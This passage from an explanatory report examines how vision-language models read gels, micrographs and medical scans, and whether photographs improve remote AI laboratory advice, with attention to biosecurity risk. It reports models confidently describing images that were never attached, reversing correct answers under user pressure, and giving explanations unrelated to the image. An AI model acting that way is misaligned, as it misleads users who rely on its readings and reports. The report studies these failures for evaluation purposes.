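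According to Kukuljan and colleagues, the model often gave a textbook description of the cell type it had chosen instead of describing the cell in the image. In one case, it misidentified a metamyelocyte, an immature white blood cell, and described the nucleus as segmented, although it was kidney-shaped and in one piece. In a separate exercise, the models scored how much each feature had contributed to their answers. When identifying platelets, which have no nucleus, they gave weight to nucleoli, structures inside the nucleus.

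The models' stated certainty barely correlated with whether they were right, at 0.03 for the standard GPT-4o, 0.05 for Gemini 2.0 and 0.002 for Llama 3.2. Extra training raised GPT-4o's correlation to 0.20 but also made the model more confident overall, including when it was wrong.

Asking for the visible evidence is still worthwhile if the user checks it. Anyone who knows what "segmented" means can check the claim "The nucleus is segmented" against the picture. For a gel, the user can ask the model to name the lane, counted from the left, and the ladder rungs just above and below the band. Asking it to "explain your reasoning" is more likely to produce a textbook paragraph. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because the study had only one expert and didn't test whether explanations helped users catch errors.

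### Descriptions of missing images

A model may confidently describe an image that the user forgot to attach. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, including biology and medicine, and sent them to models without any images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With the extra instructions that testers commonly use, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. None of these models is current, so today's rate may be different.

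The models described images that didn't exist in as much detail as real ones, without expressing doubt. They also tended to report alarming findings. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose nonexistent medical images, it named diseases far more often than it called the image normal or said that it had nothing to diagnose.

The same habit can raise test scores. The team ran MicroVQA, the microscopy test described earlier, with and without its images. The last column shows the scores with images on the questions that none of the three models answered correctly without them.

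| Model | With images | Without images | With images, remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |

Random guessing would score about 22 percent, and two of the models scored twice that without seeing any micrographs. RefineBot, the program that rewrote MicroVQA's questions, evidently didn't remove all the clues to the answers from the wording.

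The gap between the first two columns is better evidence than the last column, whose filter removed 77 percent of the questions. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on about 53 percent of questions (1 − 0.78³), so luck alone could have removed a large share. The filter also discards questions that are easy with or without the image. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between the first two columns is almost 37 points, so the images clearly mattered to that model. That gap also contradicts Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every model and test, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them.

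A user who checks can easily notice that an image is missing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that when the image is there, the answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model used it. As a simple precaution, the user can first ask for a detail that the question doesn't give away, such as the number of lanes or the handwriting on the rim of the plate. A correct reply shows that the right file arrived, but not that the model will read the bands correctly.

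### When the user suggests an answer

A question such as "Lane 4 is positive, isn't it?" suggests an answer regardless of what the image shows. There seems to be no published test of how such hints affect models' readings of gels or micrographs, and the closest evidence comes from radiology.

In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models 400 yes/no questions about medical scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a crude fake prescription that supported the wrong answer.

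The models gave up 80.1 percent of 6,488 correct answers. The rate ranged from 54.1 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6 percent for MedGemma-4B, which had extra medical training. About two thirds of the reversals came at the first objection across all the conversations, including some whose instructions said the documents were fake.

Some of the scripts cited a doctor or a radiologist, whose opinion would be real evidence, so changing an answer in response can be reasonable. But one script cited no authority, and without the prescription it still reversed about 46 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers and 60 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

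Under the same script, the forged prescription raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reversals to about 90 percent but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's to 48 percent, perhaps because it prompted the second model to re-examine the scan. In 915 conversations, a model explicitly rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40 percent of these it changed its answer later. In one reply, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" to whether both kidneys were visible, then wrote that the scan "clearly shows both kidneys".

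All four models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the leading commercial models may be much less likely to change their answers when a user disagrees. The results still suggest that such a change is poor evidence that the user was right.

*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a two-stage method for filtering out such pressure, which first strips misleading social cues from the request. The method restored the correct reading in the paper's case studies, but these can't show how often it works. A biologist can get the same protection by giving the model facts about the experiment, such as the make of the ladder, and withholding the result she hopes for or expects until it has answered. If she doubts the answer, asking again in a new conversation is safer than arguing.

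### Permission to answer "cannot tell"

VIALS can't show whether models abstain when they should. Its prompt requires a single answer, and Lau and colleagues count "cannot determine" as wrong. Changing the scoring would only partly solve this, because the test has no images for which abstaining is correct.

Such marking can rank the less useful model first. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 26 right, while model B answers 40, gets 20 right and abstains on the other 60. A would rank higher on VIALS, with 26 percent to B's 20 percent. If right answers scored +1, wrong answers −1 and abstentions 0, A would score 26 − 74 = −48 and B would score 20 − 20 = 0. A laboratory that acts on the readings would probably prefer B.

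A fairer test pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a measure called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. A model that always guesses or always abstains scores zero. The grader also needs a rule for hedged answers. *TRAPSBench* (2026) does not count it as abstaining when a model says it isn't sure but still picks an answer.

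In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of letting models abstain. They asked models questions with the right image, a blank image or a wrong image. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model.

| Condition | Unsupported answers on blank or wrong images | Refusals on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 44.7% | 1.6% |
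| Instruction to abstain when necessary | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Instruction to judge first whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Extra training in declining | 6.0% | 29.2% |

If 10 of 100 photographs are the wrong ones, the plain instruction to abstain cuts unsupported answers from four or five to fewer than one, but the model also refuses about 34 of the 90 good photographs. Those refusals lose fewer correct answers than that number suggests, because the model answered only about half of the valid questions correctly without the instruction, and some refusals prevented errors. A separate instruction to answer directly doubled the rate of unsupported answers to 89.9 percent, so requiring a model to give only a number may be a bad idea.

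Extra training reduced the rate of unsupported answers in ten open models from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent, though Ahmed, Miah and colleagues warn that their automatic graders overestimate these rates. The hardest case was still a wrong image of the same kind as the right one. After training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never answered when given a blank image, but it still answered for about 24 percent of these similar images, so a student who uploads last week's gel by mistake may get no warning.

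Blurred images pose a different problem from blank or wrong ones. When the researchers blurred some valid images, one trained version's refusal rate rose from 22 to 75 percent. More caution is the right response to blur, but the result doesn't show whether the model refused the images that had become unreadable.

### A second measurement

Agreement between two readings is much stronger evidence that they are correct when the methods make different errors. Suppose a vision-language model identifies 70 percent of cells correctly and a specialist program 95 percent, their errors are independent, and each wrong answer is equally likely to be any of five alternatives. Both will be right on 66.5 percent of cells (0.7 × 0.95) and will give the same wrong answer on only 0.3 percent (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2). When they agree, they are right 99.6 percent of the time, and a person can check the third of cells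 on which they disagree. If the same model repeats its first answer, agreement adds no information and accuracy remains 70 percent.

GSK's colony counter, described earlier, works on this principle. The errors won't be fully independent, because a blurred or unusual image is hard for every reader. In the blood-cell study by Kukuljan and colleagues, two models both scored lower on images from a different collection. DinoBloom, a small model built for blood cells, reached an F1 score of 0.87 after training on 100 images of each type, and GPT-4o reached 0.74 with the same images. On cells from the other collection, their best-trained versions scored only 0.54 and 0.50.

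Checking a diagnosis that the image doesn't justify takes another experiment rather than another reading, because the photograph doesn't contain the missing information. If lane 4 of a gel is empty, for example, repeating the reaction with DNA known to contain the gene would show whether the enzyme was inactive.

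## How far do photographs extend what a remote AI adviser can diagnose?

A photograph lets a remote adviser see things that the person in the laboratory didn't notice or couldn't name. How much this improves the advice is largely unknown. The best-known test of AI laboratory advice includes many images, but there seem to be no published scores for the same test without them. The largest trial in a real laboratory counted the images that participants uploaded but didn't measure how well the models interpreted them.

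### What a photograph adds and leaves out

Suppose a student's baker's yeast is growing slowly in a flask of broth. She looks at a drop under the microscope and writes to an AI model, "My yeast is slow this week, but the cells look normal." Her message is true, but it leaves out the tiny rods between the large oval yeast cells, which she took for dust. A photograph of the same view would show the rods, and an experienced microbiologist would suspect bacteria.

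A written report contains only what the sender thought worth mentioning, and a beginner often doesn't know what matters. Even if she had mentioned the rods, she might have called them "specks", which could mean dust, crystals or debris. The photograph records their shape even if she can't describe it.

Scientists already use photographs when they ask each other for help. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a post by the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio, describes how doctoral students show colleagues pictures of their cells or gels, but also share parts of their lab notebooks and explain what they plan to do next.

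A photograph leaves out most of an experiment's history. It doesn't show that the student opened her bottle of broth a month ago, or that the incubator was off overnight. It also can't replace a control she never ran, such as a flask of the same broth without yeast, which would have helped show whether the bacteria came from the broth.

The frame also leaves things out. At high magnification, a microscope's field of view might be 0.2 mm across and the layer of liquid 0.02 mm deep, so one photograph covers about 0.63 billionths of a litre. If the broth holds a million bacteria per millilitre, that volume contains 0.63 bacteria on average, and the chance that it contains none is

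e^(−0.63) ≈ 53 percent

Even a perfect reader given one photograph would therefore miss this contamination more than half the time. With photographs of ten different spots, the chance of missing it would fall to about 0.2 percent.

### What one reading is worth

Suppose that 20 percent of suspect cultures are contaminated, and that a model's reading is right 80 percent of the time whether the culture is contaminated or clean. For 100 suspect cultures, the results would be:

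| | Model reports contamination | Model reports a clean culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Clean | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

When the model flags a culture as contaminated, the probability that it is right is 16/32, or 50 percent. When it classifies a culture as clean, the probability of contamination falls to 4/68, or about 6 percent. Half of the flagged cultures are clean, despite the model's 80 percent accuracy, because clean cultures outnumber contaminated ones four to one. Misclassifying 20 percent of the clean cultures therefore produces as many false alarms as correct detections.

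A 50 percent probability helps the student decide what to test next, though it doesn't settle the diagnosis. She can test a culture by spreading a sample on a plate and seeing what grows, which takes a day or more. If she has enough plates for 32 cultures and tests the ones the model flagged, she will find 16 contaminated cultures, compared with six or seven if she picks 32 at random. But if she throws away every flagged culture without testing it, half of them will be healthy.

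The same calculation works for other numbers. The odds after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which for a positive reading is

share of contaminated cultures flagged / share of clean cultures flagged = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Odds of 1 to 4 (20 percent) become 1 to 1 (50 percent). The table shows how the result changes with a less accurate reader or with routine checks of cultures that nobody suspects.

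| Cultures | Accuracy of the reading | Probability before | After a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Suspect | 60% | 20% | 27% | 14% |
| Routine | 80% | 2% | 7.5% | 0.5% |

The accuracy figures are invented because nobody seems to have published any for photographs of contaminated cultures. The top VIALS score can't be used instead, since it comes from open-answer questions and this is a yes/no question.

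The 20 percent has to account for everything in the written report, or the same evidence can easily be counted twice. If the student's description of rods between the yeast cells has already raised the probability to 50 percent, a photograph of the same rods mostly confirms what she wrote. Multiplying the odds by four again would raise the probability to 80 percent with hardly any new information.

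Asking the same model again causes the same problem. A second reading with the same accuracy but independent errors would raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent if it also reported contamination. Now suppose instead that the model repeats a wrong answer 90 percent of the time. To keep its overall accuracy at 80 percent, it must repeat a right answer 97.5 percent of the time. It will then report contamination twice for 78 percent of contaminated cultures (0.8 × 0.975) and 18 percent of clean ones (0.2 × 0.9), and the probability after two positive readings is

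(0.2 × 0.78) / (0.2 × 0.78 + 0.8 × 0.18) = 52 percent

The second answer adds two points instead of thirty. Real models are probably closer to this case than to independence, judging by the repeated attempts at VIALS that Lau and colleagues report.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which comes closer than VIALS to measuring how well a model gives advice. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test covers methods useful for both beneficial and harmful research but leaves out material its makers judged too hazardous.

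Virologists with an average of nearly six years' research experience drew the questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of more than 500 submissions, 322 remained. For comparison, SecureBio also gave virologists questions matched to their specialities.

| Reader | Score | Share of experts outperformed on matched questions |
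|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 75% |
| Expert virologists, average | 22.1% | |

Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. o3's score corresponds to about 141 correct answers, so even if it got every text-only question right, it must have got at least 40 image questions right. If it got half of the text-only questions right, which seems more likely, it answered about 41 percent of the image questions correctly. That would be well above the experts' 22.1 percent, but it wouldn't show that o3 used the images.

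In a later evaluation, SecureBio charted scores separately for the full VCT, which included images, and for the text-only questions. An unreleased model outperformed every expert on the full test. Comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because the two sets contain different questions. Isolating it would require a blind baseline, in which models answer the same questions without the images, and none seems to have been published for the VCT.

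SecureBio released a revised version in July 2026. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of its 279 questions require images. Reflection AI tested 13 open models, including its own, on the 107 that don't. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for experts. The comparison didn't include several leading commercial models, but SecureBio says in the introduction to a public dashboard of its own test results that frontier models have surpassed human experts.

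The marking may exaggerate the gap between models and experts. In the format that Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and the reader must select every correct one and no others. If a question has six statements and a reader judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the rest, the reader gets the question right with probability p⁶. A score of 56.4 percent then corresponds to p = 0.91, and 21.1 percent to p = 0.77. The models would still be better than the experts at judging single statements, but by 14 percentage points instead of 35.

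### Beating experts on one test and failing another

A model can outperform experts on the VCT and still be unreliable. o3 did so while getting more than half of the questions wrong. On VIALS, the best models got almost three quarters wrong when they relied on direct reading. The two results seem contradictory mainly because the VCT has a low expert baseline and VIALS has none.

SecureBio was surprised by how badly the experts did. It explains that each answer in the key represents the consensus of a few virologists, which any one virologist may not share, while a model has learned from the writings of many. This is plausible, but errors in the answer key may also have contributed. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it wondered how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

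Background knowledge also helps more with diagnosis than with measurement. Suppose the student writes that her yeast is growing slowly, smells sour and came from an old bottle of broth, and asks what to check. A model could reasonably suggest looking for bacteria without using her photograph. Background knowledge won't help if she asks how many rods are in the picture. Many VIALS questions are like this second one. Lau and colleagues leave decisions about what to do next for future tests to cover.

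Models can also score well on questions about medical images without being given the images, as the earlier pathology examples showed. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) compared models on 2,548 cases. MedGemma-27B-text, which received only the questions, scored 55.3 percent. Two models that were also given the X-rays scored lower, at 47.9 and 46.6 percent. The best model with images scored 68.8 percent, so the X-rays were still useful to a model that could interpret them.

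*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) reports that one closed commercial model averaged 50 percent on multiple-choice questions about tissue slides without seeing the slides, twice what guessing would give. HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a small medical model, averaged 34.7 percent without the slides and 52.7 percent with them.

Neither study proves that the same thing happens on the VCT, whose questions went through a different kind of review. But until someone tests models on the VCT without the images, a high score is weak evidence that a model can interpret them.

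A diagnosis based on background knowledge will often be correct, because most problems have common causes. It is most likely to fail when the cause is unusual. A photograph could be most valuable then, since it might show something the written report gave no reason to expect. But a model that favours the usual answer, as models did when counting altered animals, is also most likely to overlook what the photograph shows in these cases.

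### A trial with novices

A test score also can't show whether advice helps someone do an experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a workflow with possible harmful uses. The trial used no dangerous microbes.

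The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, was one of the funders. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

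The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI models completed them (5.2 percent), as did five people without them (6.6 percent). The comparison is weak evidence about whether the models helped, because so few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at success rates this low. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

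They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. It estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of people complete a task without AI, about 14 percent would complete it with AI, though the data are consistent with anything from a fall to 7 percent to a rise to 26 percent.

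The AI group made more partial progress than the internet group. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members completed the step. The clearest difference in finished work was in cell culture, which 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group completed. That difference was not quite statistically significant overall, but it was among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

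### What happened to the photographs

Sixty percent of the AI group uploaded images for a model to analyse. The true share may be higher, because the count covers only uploads to OpenAI and Google models. The logs for Anthropic's Claude, which generated about a quarter of the text, didn't include uploaded files.

Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images were more likely to succeed at cell culture, a task in which looking at the cells matters. An increase of one standard deviation in uploads multiplied the odds of success by 0.95, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.52. For someone with the group's average chance of 69 percent, that interval corresponds to a chance of about 57 to 77 percent, so the data are consistent with either a useful benefit or a serious drawback.

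The comparison also can't separate cause from effect, because Hong and colleagues didn't randomly assign anyone to send images. People whose cells are dying may send more photographs than people whose cells look healthy, so photographs could help everyone who sends them and still show no link with success. The paper also doesn't report how accurately the models read the images.

More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without an AI model or a teacher. This was far more than the researchers expected, because they had assumed that people would struggle to judge the health of cells without a mentor. Judging cells may therefore have held people back less than the researchers thought. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who learn from a video what healthy cells look like can judge their own, so they may have less need to send photographs to a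 model.

In the cloning task, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Better reading of photographs wouldn't have fixed that.

### From an accurate reading to useful help

A photograph improves advice only if the model would have been wrong without it. It can also make advice worse, by leading a model away from a correct answer. If T is the share of cases in which the model gives the right advice from text alone, g the share of its wrong answers that the photograph corrects, and h the share of its right answers that the photograph spoils, the net change is

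(1 − T) × g − T × h

With photographs, a model that misreads images fairly often might correct 20 percent of the cases it would get wrong from text alone (g = 0.2) and spoil 12 percent of those it would get right (h = 0.12). If its text-only advice is right in half of all cases, photographs correct 10 cases in 100 and spoil 6, for a net gain of 4. If its text-only advice is right in 80 percent of cases, photographs correct only 4 in 100 and spoil almost 10. The gains and losses balance when text-only accuracy, T, equals g / (g + h), or 62.5 percent.

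So as a model's general knowledge improves, its reading of images has to improve too, or photographs will start to make its advice worse. A model could avoid this by giving little weight to uncertain readings, but current models are poor at that, judging by how often their confident readings on VIALS were wrong.

Nobody seems to have measured g or h for laboratory advice. VIALS measures how often a reading is correct, but some wrong readings, such as a slight miscount of colonies, do no harm. The VCT measures how often the advice is right when the question includes its image, and that rate combines all the terms in the formula.

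### What this means for risk assessment

People who assess the risks of AI in biology want to know whether image input gives inexperienced users help that used to require an expert in the room. The evidence can be used to argue either way.

**Photographs remove a limit on remote help, which otherwise relies on written descriptions.** SecureBio writes that a student can now describe a failed experiment, show an image and receive guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. The image makes that difference only if relying on written descriptions was a real obstacle, the user photographs the right thing, the model reads the details that determine what to do next, and the user can carry out the advice.

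Evidence is growing that models can read images well enough to help find faults. Software tools more than doubled Claude Opus 5's score on VIALS, and the yeast example shows that even a reader that is 80 percent accurate can make the search for a fault much more efficient. But the VCT results don't show that images contribute to the advice, and at least some of the novices in the trial never sent any.

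One argument is that models read photographs too unreliably to extend what a remote adviser can diagnose. Models score low on direct reading, and beginners are the people least able to spot a wrong reading. The argument holds only if the errors affect decisions, not just the last digit of a measurement, and persist despite software tools, newer models and cheap follow-up tests. The photograph must also be necessary, meaning that a model couldn't give good advice from a written report alone.

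That last condition is the hardest to defend. Open models already score more than twice as high as experts on the text-only VCT questions. Specialists wrote those questions, though, and a beginner may not know enough to describe her problem as well. The trial isn't enough to support the argument, because it was too small to rule out a doubling of success and it tested models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

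Neither argument is proven, but they don't deserve equal weight in decisions. Models' poor direct reading of images offers little reassurance, because users can get around it with tools, a second test or a better description. A high VCT score is a good reason to take AI advice seriously, with or without pictures, but it doesn't show that photographs have improved the advice.

A trial on a harmless task could measure the effect of photographs directly by giving every participant the same AI model and letting only half of them send it images. If 69 percent succeeded without images, as in the AI group on the cell culture task, detecting a rise to 80 percent by the usual statistical standards would take about 240 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had a third as many per group.

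A cheaper experiment, which needs no laboratory, would use written reports of harmless experimental failures with known causes. Researchers would give each report to a model with the photograph from that experiment, with no photograph, and with a photograph from a different experiment. Experts who didn't know which version the model had received would judge its advice. The first two conditions would give g and h, and the third would test whether the model can detect a photograph that doesn't match the report.
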